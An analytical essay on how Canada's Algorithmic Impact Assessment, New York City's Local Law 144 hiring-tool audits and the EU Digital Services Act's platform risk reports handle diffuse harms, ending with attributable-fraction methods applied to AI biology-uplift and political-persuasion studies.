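The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make, or help an official make, an administrative decision about a client. An administrative decision is one that affects a person's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as a decision on a visa, a benefit or a government job. The directive binds most federal institutions but not private companies, provinces or cities. Its stated aim is to reduce risks to clients, federal institutions and "Canadian society". The latest amendments date from June 2025. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for fitting a US risk framework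 to Canadian rules, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply.

Departments fill in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and they publish the second set of results. The current version, described on the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, has 65 questions about risk. The answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points:

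- Project, including the reasons for automating and who the clients are: 22
- System, including who built it: 17
- Algorithm, including whether it is secret or hard to explain: 15
- Type of decision: 8
- Impact, including how long the effects last and whether they can be reversed: 52
- Data, including who collected it and how sensitive it is: 55

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, ask what the department has done to manage the risks, such as consulting lawyers, keeping an audit trail or letting people appeal. A department that earns at least 80% of these points, or 62, can deduct 15% from its raw score. A department that earns fewer gets no deduction.

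The final score, as a percentage of the maximum raw score, determines the impact level. The main consequences in the directive's 2023 text are listed below. Government of Canada (2025) guidance on peer review still requires review by at least one expert at levels II and III.

| Level | Score | Peer review | Who decides | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | None | The system may decide alone | None |
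| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may decide alone | None |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person makes the final decision | Head of the department |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person makes the final decision | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

Other duties grow with the level. At Level I, a department doesn't have to tell clients it is using an automated system, and it only has to publish a general explanation of how the system reaches common results. At higher levels, it must give notice in plain language and explain a refusal to the person refused. Staff training begins with documentation at Level II and becomes a recurring course at Level IV.

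Surprisingly for an impact assessment, the impact section accounts for less than a third of the points, slightly fewer than the data section. A system with the worst possible impact score and no other points would get 52 out of 169, or 31%, and be rated "moderate impact".

Staff who don't know the answer to a question are also instructed to pick the option with the lowest score. A department that has never studied an effect therefore scores the same as one that studied it carefully and found nothing. This matters a great deal for harms that build up slowly, because staff usually don't know the answers to questions about them.

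### Communities and ecosystems

According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the questionnaire is meant to assess effects on the rights, health and economic interests of "individuals or communities", and on the sustainability of an ecosystem. Taken literally, this broad list could include effects on a labour market, or on a town whose residents all lose access to a benefit.

The questions are narrower than the list. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the revised questionnaire. In four questions, departments rate the effect of a decision from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". These questions cover rights and freedoms; equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy; health and well-being; and economic interests. All four refer to "individuals", and none of the risk questions requires departments to rate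 the effect on a community.

A few questions in Canada's questionnaire come close to covering broader harms, but only among the department's own clients. Departments must say whether they serve "equity denied groups", whether some groups of clients will suffer the worst effects, and whether people could lose out because the system is *not* applied to them. Departments must also say whether the system will have major effects on staff numbers or roles, so job losses count if they happen inside the department.

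Canadian society appears in the risk questions only once, where departments describe the "positive impacts" they expect. The EU's criteria for adding high-risk uses have a similar bias, since they mention society at large only as a beneficiary.

Canada's questionnaire has two questions about effects on ecosystems, one for building and running the system and one for the decision it supports. In the worked case below, "little to no impact" scored one point. If "very high impact" scores four, the two questions are worth at most 8 of the 169 points, or under 5%. A system could therefore do serious environmental damage and still be rated Level I.

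The questionnaire focuses on individuals because it grew out of administrative law, which is largely about treating the person in front of an official fairly. A conscientious department could also describe harm to a community in one of the text boxes, and a reader might notice it there. But the text doesn't change the score, which determines whether an outside expert reviews the system.

### A federal hiring tool, scored

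The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which runs the directive, completed one of the published assessments itself, for a hiring tool. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describe a pilot of Knockri's software for about 350 candidates for administrative and executive jobs. Candidates record spoken answers to interview questions, and the software transcribes each answer and compares it with a list of desirable behaviours. A candidate who mentions six of ten listed behaviours scores 60% on that question, and her overall score is the average across questions.

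The assessment used an earlier version of the questionnaire. Its raw score was 33, made up as follows:

- 16 points for data. Twelve of these came from three answers: an outside party had collected the training data, an outside party collected the candidates' recordings, and the software connected to other IT systems.
- 13 points for impact. Four were for using a system that another part of the organisation, or someone outside it, had developed. Two were for partial automation and two for effects that staff rated as reversible and brief. The other five came from rating five kinds of effect, on people and on the environment, at "little to no impact", which scores one point each.
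- 3 points because the algorithm was a trade secret.
- 1 point because the decision concerned employment.

The maximum raw score was then 126, according to an older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page. A score of 33 is 26.2% of that, which is Level II. But the department earned 37 of the 46 points then available for managing risk, or 80.4%, which was just enough for the deduction. The deduction cut the score to 28, which is 22.2% of the maximum, or Level I.

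If the department had scored 36 points for managing risk instead of 37, it would have had 78.3% and no deduction. The tool would then have been at Level II, and an outside expert would have had to review it. One of the 37 points is hard to justify. The department said it would de-identify personal information, which means removing the details that show whose it is. But when asked how, it wrote that it would delete the information after five years, or earlier on request, which is a useful but different protection.

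Other answers also look generous. The department said the system would not use personal information as input, although the input was recordings of candidates talking about their past work. It also said scoring an interview required no judgement or discretion.

Asked about economic interests, the department expected "little to no impact" on individuals because the labour market mostly determines their prospects and the number of job openings "remains static" whatever the selection method. Hedden and Raghavan make the same point about shared hiring models. It is a fair point about the total number of jobs, but the question was about individuals. A candidate whom the software misjudges may lose a job she would otherwise have got, and the department left that loss off the form by arguing from the market as a whole.

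A more honest answer would not have changed the level. If the department had chosen "very high impact" for economic interests, and that answer scores four points, the raw score would have risen to 36. The deduction would then have lowered it to 30.6, or 24.3%, which is still Level I. One doubtful point for de-identification affected the result more than the worst possible rating for the tool's possible effect on people's livelihoods would have, which is the drift Metcalf and colleagues warned about.

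The pilot had safeguards. A human resources adviser was to review every candidate regardless of score, and candidates could ask for an interview in person or challenge the result. The department also planned to compare the software's scores with human ratings and across demographic groups. Its motive was reasonable, since interviewing 400 people in person takes more than 400 hours. However, Level I did not require the human review, so another department with the same questionnaire score could have let the software decide alone.

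The deduction can also reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose another system had a lower raw score than the interview tool, 30, but earned fewer than 37 points for managing risk. It would get no deduction, so its final score of 30 would be higher than the interview tool's 28. The deduction is often harmless. In another Government of Canada assessment, it lowered the score from 54 to 46, and the system stayed at Level II.

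### What researchers found in the published assessments

Because departments must publish their results, outsiders can check this kind of arithmetic, which they can't do for most of the company risk assessments covered earlier. But World Privacy Forum (2024) counted only 22 published assessments by August 2024, more than four years after compliance became compulsory. The federal register of AI systems, launched in November 2025, lists more than 400 systems. Many of those fall outside the directive because they don't make or support decisions about clients, but the gap still shows that much of the government's use of AI never goes through the questionnaire.

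*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined an assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews. It criticised the yes-or-no questions, some of them subjective, for leaving no room to elaborate. The questions about data covered only its general type. Departments only had to say whether they had a documented process for safeguards. The assessment contained little about why the tool might go wrong. The paper concludes that such assessments see the forest but "neglect the trees", meaning they focus on effects at the expense of technical detail.

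This finding is compatible with the interview case, where most of the points came from technical and administrative features. The questionnaire mentions many effects but requires little evidence about them and gives them little weight. Its technical questions cover who collected the data and whether the algorithm is secret. These are easy to answer but provide little information about how the system could fail.

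The revised questionnaire is better in this respect. It asks departments to explain each rating of an effect on people. It also adds questions about whether the training data represents the clients, whether the data contains biases, and what happens to people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks.

*Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), which analyses the federal register, notes that impact assessments work only as well as institutions' incentives and practices allow. Each department fills in its own questionnaire, and a high score means more work for the department. In the interview case, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat wrote the questions, answered them and was responsible for overseeing compliance. Its answers are probably sincere, but nobody outside the project had to question them before launch, because those answers placed the tool at a level that requires no review.

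*Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (Government of Canada, 2024), a set of amendments proposed in November 2024, would require departments to document complaints, "unexpected impacts" and cases where staff overrule the system after launch, and to use this evidence to correct problems. Departments could then catch harms that nobody thought of when filling in the form, provided that somebody connects those harms with the system.

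### New York City's impact ratio

New York City took almost the opposite approach. Its Local Law 144 of 2021 applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them.

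The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a screener passes 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 0.6. For tools that give scores instead of a pass or fail, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. They calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. They can leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data, and they don't have to look at age or disability.

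US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, and 0.6 is well below that. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, though it risks a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law.

The ratio improves on the Canadian score because it worsens as this particular harm worsens. It also doesn't require tracing what happened to individual applicants. If women had passed at the same rate as men, 20 more women would have got through, and the auditor doesn't need to know which 20. In that sense, New York's audit measures a harm that appears only in aggregate, though only within the results of a single tool.

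The ratio also has limits. A screener that passes 3% of women and 5% of men has the same ratio, 0.6, as one that passes 30% and 50%, although the gap is two women in every hundred rather than twenty. A tool that picks applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 for every group but would be useless. An audit may also combine data from several employers, as long as each employer relying on it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Pooling of this kind hid the shortfalls for Black applicants in the pymetrics data.

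### Who decides whether a tool is covered

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" an employer's discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined this phrase narrowly in its 2023 rules. A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

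Suppose an employer ranks applicants by a software score, a work sample and a recruiter's opinion. The law covers the software if the score has a weight of 34% and the other two have 33% each, but not if all three weights are equal, although hardly any applicant would get a different result. Most recruiters don't use numerical weights, so an employer can say that its staff consider the score along with everything else.

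The employer makes this judgement itself and doesn't have to tell anyone. A provider that claims an exemption from the EU's rules for high-risk systems must document its reasoning and register the system. In New York, an employer that decides the law doesn't apply to it has nothing to file, so it looks the same from the outside as one that is breaking the law by doing nothing.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. Because employers have discretion, this doesn't show that the other 373 broke the law. Some may not use such tools, some may have decided that their tools aren't covered, and some may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an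 outsider who finds nothing can't tell which explanation applies.

Researchers found 18 audit reports among 391 employers, and nearly all showed ratios above 0.8. Hiring software in New York may be fairer than its critics suppose. However, an employer with a bad ratio has a strong incentive to conclude that its tool isn't covered, so the published audits could look good even if other tools perform badly. The 18 reports are too few to support conclusions about the market.

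In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement, which depends largely on complaints. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. Three quarters of the test calls that the state's auditors made about such tools to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

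Complaints are a poor basis for enforcing this law. An applicant who gets no notice doesn't know that software scored her, so she doesn't know to complain. Even if she suspects it, she can't see how much weight the employer gave the score.

### The hiring example under both

At level A, where the model rejects the applicant and no person sees her application, both sets of rules can apply. Canada's would apply only if the employer were a federal department. The department would publish an assessment and tell her how to challenge the decision, but if the model scored as low as the interview software, it could lawfully reject her by itself. In New York the employer would clearly need an audit, because it would be relying on the model's output alone. The audit wouldn't assess her own case. If the model wrongly rejects one in five qualified people in every group, all the ratios are 1 and the audit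 shows no disparity between groups.

Canada's directive and New York City's law differ at Level B, where a recruiter rejects the applicant because of a low score. The directive covers technology that "either assists or replaces" human judgement, so adding a recruiter lowers the tool's impact score only a little. In New York, adding the same recruiter can take the tool outside the law altogether. This is odd for jobs that attract thousands of applications, because the recruiter has the least time to disagree with the tool.

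At level C, every employer rejects her. In the earlier calculation, 1,000 qualified people applied to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejected one in five. If the errors affect men and women at the same rate, each employer's impact ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.8, or 1, whether the employers use separate screeners or share one model that rejects the same 200 people everywhere. If the shared model marks women down, all ten audits should show the disparity, provided the employers publish them, but they wouldn't show that the same women were rejected each time.

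Ten Canadian departments sharing a model would each file their own assessment too. The questionnaire asks who developed the system and what share of the department's clients it will assess, but not who else uses it. Canada has the advantage of publishing the results on a single public website, so a researcher or the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat could notice ten departments naming the same vendor and ask whether they reject the same people. No one is required to check, and the forms don't contain the applicant records needed to find out.

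Neither set of rules measures the market-wide change at level D. If employers halve their entry-level hiring and the screener now passes 15 of 100 women and 25 of 100 men, the impact ratio is still 0.6. In Canada, a department could mention the shrinking market when it explains the effect on economic interests. But the question is about the individuals the department's own decisions affect, and staff who don't know the answer are instructed to choose the lowest score.

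## Platform risk reports under the EU Digital Services Act

Canada's questionnaire and New York City's audit each cover one tool used by one organisation. The EU's Digital Services Act is much broader, requiring the largest online platforms and search engines to assess their effects on elections, public debate and mental health. Most of these harms are diffuse. The first companies had to comply in August 2023, so there is now a record of what companies write when required to look for such harms.

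### What companies have to assess

The duty applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the European Commission has designated them. KPMG (2026) counted 23 platforms and two search engines in 2025, including TikTok, Facebook, LinkedIn and the online marketplace Temu.

Under Article 34, each company must assess the systemic risks that stem from the design or functioning of its service, from related systems such as algorithms, or from the way people use it. It must do this every year, and also before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. The article lists four groups:

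- the spread of illegal content
- effects on fundamental rights, including privacy, non-discrimination and media pluralism
- effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- effects on public health, minors, gender-based violence, and people's physical and mental well-being

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that the Act gives this list instead of a single definition of systemic risk. Unlike the AI Act, the Digital Services Act does not require a risk to be specific to advanced capabilities.

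For the last three groups, companies must consider "any actual or foreseeable negative effects" (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*, 2022, online copy from the EU's fundamental rights agency, FRA), so they can't wait for a harm to happen before assessing it. The Act sets no minimum number of victims, but consequences for a person's well-being must be serious to count. The assessment should be proportionate to the severity and probability of each risk.

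The phrase "stemming from" in Article 34 implies a loose causal link between the service and the harm, without imposing the but-for test. Because the article covers the use people make of a service, the assessment can include harms that depend on another person's decision. If 300 fake accounts spread a rumour that polling stations have closed, the platform has to consider the effect on the election even though it wrote none of the posts.

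The screener in the hiring example falls outside the Act at all four levels because it is neither a platform nor a search engine. The Act does cover LinkedIn. If LinkedIn ranked women lower as candidates, the effect on their right to non-discrimination would count, and LinkedIn could see whether the same women ranked low for every employer. A fall in the number of entry-level jobs isn't in any of the four groups, so it would count only if an assessor could describe it as an effect on a fundamental right.

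### Mitigation, audits and publication

Article 35 requires a company to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it finds. These can include changes to its platform's design, default settings or recommender system (the software that chooses what each user sees). Under Article 37, the company must also pay an independent auditor to check its compliance every year. According to *Doing Audits Right?* (2025), the company must correct any deficiencies the auditor finds and document the corrections in a separate implementation report.

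Article 42 requires companies to publish the risk assessment, the audit and the implementation report within three months of receiving the audit, though they may remove confidential information. This makes publication slow. The first assessments were due to the Commission in August 2023. According to the DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports* (2024), 19 of the 25 designated services published theirs for the first time between 22 November and 4 December 2024, about 15 months later.

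Auditors have few standards for judging an assessment. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), which studied moderation around an election using eight platforms' reports, notes that regulators have given no guidance on method. Only Facebook and Instagram, which have the same owner, used the same approach. An auditor can check that a company followed its own procedure, but compliance is weak evidence that the procedure could have found the harm.

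### What the published reports contain

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, in *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025), welcomed the first round of reports as a step towards accountability, since major platforms had never reported on how they might contribute to systemic risks. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group was more critical in its *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025). Kroet (2025) quoted the group's view that the reports fail to "adequately assess and address the actual harms" that platforms cause.

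A common complaint is that companies wrote mainly about what users post and much less about their own design. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) found that this was still largely true of the second round, published in November 2025, and that neither round included measures of whether the safeguards worked. Meta, for example, reported that Facebook had removed 6.8 million items about suicide, self-injury and eating disorders in the first quarter of 2025, and had found 98.9% of them before any user reported them. Readers can't judge from these figures how well the safeguards worked without also knowing how many such items stayed up or how many people saw them.

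The emphasis on removed posts is convenient for the companies. Removed posts are easier to measure than a recommender system's effect on its users, and they were written by other people, whereas the company chose the recommender system.

Later studies found little improvement. Liberties and EPD, two European civil society groups, compared how the reports published in 2024 and 2025 covered civic discourse and elections and saw no substantive change. ECNL, a civic freedoms nonprofit, reviewed three rounds from five platforms and found reports of more than 100 pages that still lacked specifics (ECNL 2026).

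Regulators have narrowed the exercise too. National authorities and the Commission publish a joint yearly summary of the most prominent risks. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the first summary for covering only risks that had already materialised, although the law also covers foreseeable ones. It adds that the summary doesn't show which source supports which claim. The second summary, by the European Board for Digital Services (2026), came out in July and focuses particularly on protecting minors.

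### TikTok's report on repeated content

TikTok's 2025 report covers a diffuse harm. The app's For You feed recommends more of whatever holds a user's attention, so someone who lingers on a video about loneliness may see dozens more, all within TikTok's rules. The harm comes from the accumulation rather than any single video, and most people who watch one are unharmed.

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) shows that TikTok acknowledged the problem its critics call a rabbit hole, which it calls "Concentrated Content". The company wrote that recommendations based on past behaviour may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm their well-being even when every video is permitted.

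TikTok then rated the severity of the risk "Medium-High" and its probability "Likely", which gave a risk of "Medium-High" before safeguards and "Medium" after them. But these ratings apply to a whole category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes spending too long on the app, comparing oneself with others and copying dangerous stunts. They also cover children and adults together. A reader can't tell how TikTok rated repeated content by itself, and pooling can hide a problem here, as it did in the pymetrics data.

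TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", which spaces out similar videos on subjects such as extreme dieting or mental health. TikTok doesn't disclose how many similar videos it allows in a row, stating only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

The evidence for the lower rating includes the number of videos TikTok removed after users reported them. Between July 2024 and March 2025, it removed 20,766 such videos about suicide and self-harm and 57,325 about dangerous activities. As Isola points out, these figures can't show whether dispersion works, because dispersion applies to videos that TikTok leaves up.

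TikTok also reported that 2,619,937 people in the EU had filtered out particular words or hashtags. It has well over 100 million users there, so fewer than 3% had done so. The figure counts the people who used the filter but does not measure what happened to their feeds afterwards.

None of this is a causal estimate. It would be hard to get one from ordinary viewing records, because unhappy people may seek out sad videos, and a link between mood and viewing wouldn't show which came first. An experiment could test whether the feed itself affects mood. Suppose TikTok gave 100,000 randomly chosen users its current feed and another 100,000 a feed with stricter spacing. If 8% of the first group and 3% of the second saw five videos about sadness in a row, the stricter feed would have spared about 5,000 people that sequence, though it would be impossible to tell which people. Surveys of both groups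 could then show whether their mood differed.

TikTok can run controlled experiments on its product. Chapman and Steinberg compared its EU report with internal documents from US lawsuits over harm to children. The documents describe controlled tests of screen-time tools that reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. They also indicate that managers would accept at most a 5% fall in time spent. The top tenth of 13- to 17-year-olds by use spent at least 242 minutes a day on the app, and a 5% cut would have left a teenager who spent 242 minutes with about 230.

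The same documents contain adoption rates that would have been useful in the EU report. About 1.5% of users had turned on screen-time breaks, compared with 77% to 91% for a daily limit that TikTok switched on by default. The documents are imperfect evidence because lawyers suing TikTok selected most of them, many are undated, and they mainly concern Americans. They also measure time on the app more than repetition in the feed. But they make it difficult to argue that TikTok left out such figures because it could not produce them.

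An auditor could have noticed the mismatch between dispersion and the removal figures without any technical knowledge. But audits don't seem to have played much part in the enforcement that followed. When the Commission described the evidence for its first findings on TikTok's design, it mentioned the company's risk reports, internal data, scientific research and interviews with experts, but no audit.

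### Vague paperwork or slow pressure

One interpretation is that a broad duty produces vague reports because nobody knows what would satisfy it. The law firm Slaughter and May argues that regulated companies should be able to know with reasonable certainty how to comply, and notes that the Act mentions addictive design only in its recitals, which have no formal legal force. The complaint about the lack of guidance is fair, but it doesn't fully excuse vague reports, because Article 34 itself names mental well-being as an interest to protect and requires companies to consider how their recommender systems affect the risks.

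Others expect the duty to work gradually. *Making systemic risk assessments work* describes a "virtuous loop" in which companies publish assessments, civil society groups criticise them, and the standard becomes clearer with each round. It argues that public authorities should let others decide the content of that standard, because freedom of expression limits what authorities may demand. Evidence from the first rounds suggests that criticism alone has changed little. The Commission's cases are a better test of the duty, since the Commission can demand internal documents and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

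In the quickest case, TikTok launched a version of its app in France and Spain in April 2024 that rewarded people for watching videos with points they could exchange for vouchers. TikTok had not first assessed the risk of addiction, although Article 34 requires this for such a feature. The Commission opened proceedings over the missing assessment, which did not require proof that the points had made anyone addicted. TikTok suspended the scheme within days, and by August it had made a binding commitment to keep the scheme out of the EU.

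Challenging a poor risk assessment takes longer than challenging a missing one. The European Commission opened a case against Temu in October 2024 and fined it €200 million in May 2026. According to EconoTimes' *EU Gives Temu Four Months to Carry Out Digital Services Act Plan* (2026), the company had not adequately assessed how illegal products on its site could harm consumers. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu must now base its analysis on evidence from its own marketplace and use "reliable metrics" to check whether its measures work.

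The fine against Temu shows that a platform can be penalised for a weak risk report alone. The Commission treated mitigation as a separate question, and *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* contains only preliminary findings on it. But harm from dangerous goods is relatively easy to trace, because an inspector can order a toy, test it and compare the result with what Temu wrote in its report. The case therefore doesn't establish that the risk assessment duty works for harms that appear only in aggregate.

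The cases about TikTok's design come closer to doing so. The Commission opened its investigation in February 2024. In its preliminary findings two years later, it objected that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It also wanted TikTok to change the app's basic design, for example by phasing out endless scrolling. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

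The European Commission published a second set of findings, on rabbit holes, on 6 November 2026 in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. Martin (2026) reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments but, in the Commission's view, had failed to analyse them properly. TikTok's report was vague but still useful, because naming the risk made it harder for the company to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

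To establish a breach of Article 34, the Commission has to show that TikTok didn't look carefully enough at a foreseeable effect, not that the feed made a particular teenager depressed. Article 35 is more demanding, because deciding whether a safeguard is "effective" requires some evidence of what it changes. Both sets of findings are provisional and TikTok can still contest them, so no final decision yet confirms that this approach works for repeated exposure.

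Causation is harder to establish for elections. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, an ultranationalist, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election, and local groups accused TikTok of amplifying his campaign. EFF, a US digital rights group, used the episode to examine the limits of TikTok's published account of election risks. Romania's constitutional court annulled the vote, and in December the Commission opened proceedings over how TikTok had managed those risks. The Commission does not seem to have issued a final decision. Even with full access to TikTok's data, investigators would struggle to establish how many votes the feed had changed.

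The first reading is right about most of the reports, but the second correctly describes what the Commission can do with them if it is willing to investigate for years. In the meantime, people have kept using the feed that the Commission now considers harmful.

### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first AI chatbot designated under the Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It will then have to assess and reduce systemic risks, pay for yearly audits, publish the results and give researchers access to data.

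*What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts the number of people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million, about three and a half times the threshold. But many ChatGPT conversations don't involve a web search, and it is unclear whether the duties cover them. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function could count as one of the "related systems" that Article 34 mentions.

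The duties under the Digital Services Act clearly apply when a voter asks ChatGPT where the parties stand on pensions and it searches the web for an answer. If a lonely teenager talks to ChatGPT every night for six months without triggering a search, OpenAI could argue that the effect on her mental health has nothing to do with its search engine. Yet the second case is closer to the harm for which the European Commission is pursuing TikTok.

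At least for search, the designation brings in harms that OpenAI's own policies leave out. Article 34 covers effects on civic discourse even if they fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. It also covers the combined effect of many slightly wrong summaries of political news, which the EU code's entry on manipulation doesn't cover.

OpenAI will also have to consider media pluralism, including how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects the publishers it cites or omits. Outside researchers may be able to check OpenAI's assessment. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the research group AlgorithmWatch is already using the Act's data access rules to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Researchers approved under the same rules could request data from OpenAI, and others could collect publicly accessible data from ChatGPT's interface.

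They may not want to wait for OpenAI's own report. If publication takes as long as it did in the first round, the public will see ChatGPT's first risk assessment around April 2028.

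## How far direct and diffuse harms can be measured

A controlled trial of TikTok's feed could show that spacing sad videos more strictly spared thousands of people a run of them, without showing which people. Epidemiologists routinely get results like this. They can estimate how many lung cancers smoking causes in a country, but they usually can't tell whether a particular smoker's cancer would have developed without cigarettes.

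Their methods can quantify some harms that only a broad definition covers. Some claims about harm under a narrow definition need the same methods, including the claim that a chatbot makes a novice more capable in a laboratory.

### The attributable fraction

The calculation starts from relative risk, or RR, which is the risk among people exposed to something divided by the risk among people who are not. The attributable fraction among the exposed is

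(RR − 1) / RR

Suppose 300 users of a product fall ill in a year, and a similar group without the product would have had 200 cases. The relative risk (RR) is 300 ÷ 200, or 1.5, and the attributable fraction is (1.5 − 1) ÷ 1.5, or one third. The product is therefore responsible for 100 of the 300 cases, though no one can say which 100. Some legal thresholds for liability are based on fractions like this.

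The share of cases due to the product is smaller across a whole population if few people use it. If users make up a tenth of the population, everyone else has 1,800 cases at the ordinary rate. Adding the 300 cases among users gives 2,100, and the product accounts for 100 of them, just under 5%.

This estimate depends on 200 being the right expected number of cases. If the people who chose the product were already 20% more likely to fall ill, the expected number is 240, and the fraction of cases attributed to the product drops from a third to a fifth. The numbers must also be large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, since three cases where two were expected would also give a third but could easily be chance. Finally, one group's use of the product must not affect the other group.

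Another limit, which Sander Greenland and James Robins pointed out in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (1988), is that the formula measures a net excess. If the product makes 150 people ill and protects 50 others, the total is still 300 and the formula still gives 100. The formula also leaves out anyone who fell ill in March because of the product but would otherwise have fallen ill in October. Even with a perfect comparison group, the result is only a minimum for the number of people harmed.

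### Uplift in a laboratory

Counterfactual uplift concerns one person, one model and one task, but researchers have to compare groups to test it, because the same novice cannot attempt a task for the first time both with and without a chatbot.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the other group (6.6%).

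The trial's relative risk is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, and the trial can't rule out either end of this range. At the top end, the attributable fraction is 1.62 ÷ 2.62, or 62%, so AI would account for most of the successes among people who had it. At the bottom end, access to AI would have cut the success rate by about three quarters.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that, by their later calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

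Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They decided on the pooled analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

The trial is weak evidence about whether a model released today crosses a company's weapons threshold. Two newer models came out before it ended, and current ones are far more capable. Participants could also switch freely between models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so even a large result would have reflected frontier AI in general, not the marginal risk from one company's model. To estimate harm rather than capability, an assessor still has to guess how many people would attempt an attack.

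### Persuasion in experiments and in ordinary use

Experiments on political persuasion have had far larger samples and clearer results. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports 76,977 responses from British adults, covering 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to change their mind, and rated the statement again. One version of GPT-4o moved opinion by nearly 12 points compared with a control group. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

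Views of candidates seem harder to shift than views on issues. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Lin and colleagues in which chatbot conversations moved candidate preferences by about 2 to 3 points on a similar scale, and roughly a third of the effect remained after a month. The conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign is uncertain (Nature Asia, 2025).

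Opinions are an unreliable guide to what people will do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions after they talked to a model for about seven minutes. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the models and strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so a test that measures only changes in opinion could miss a model's ability to mobilise supporters.

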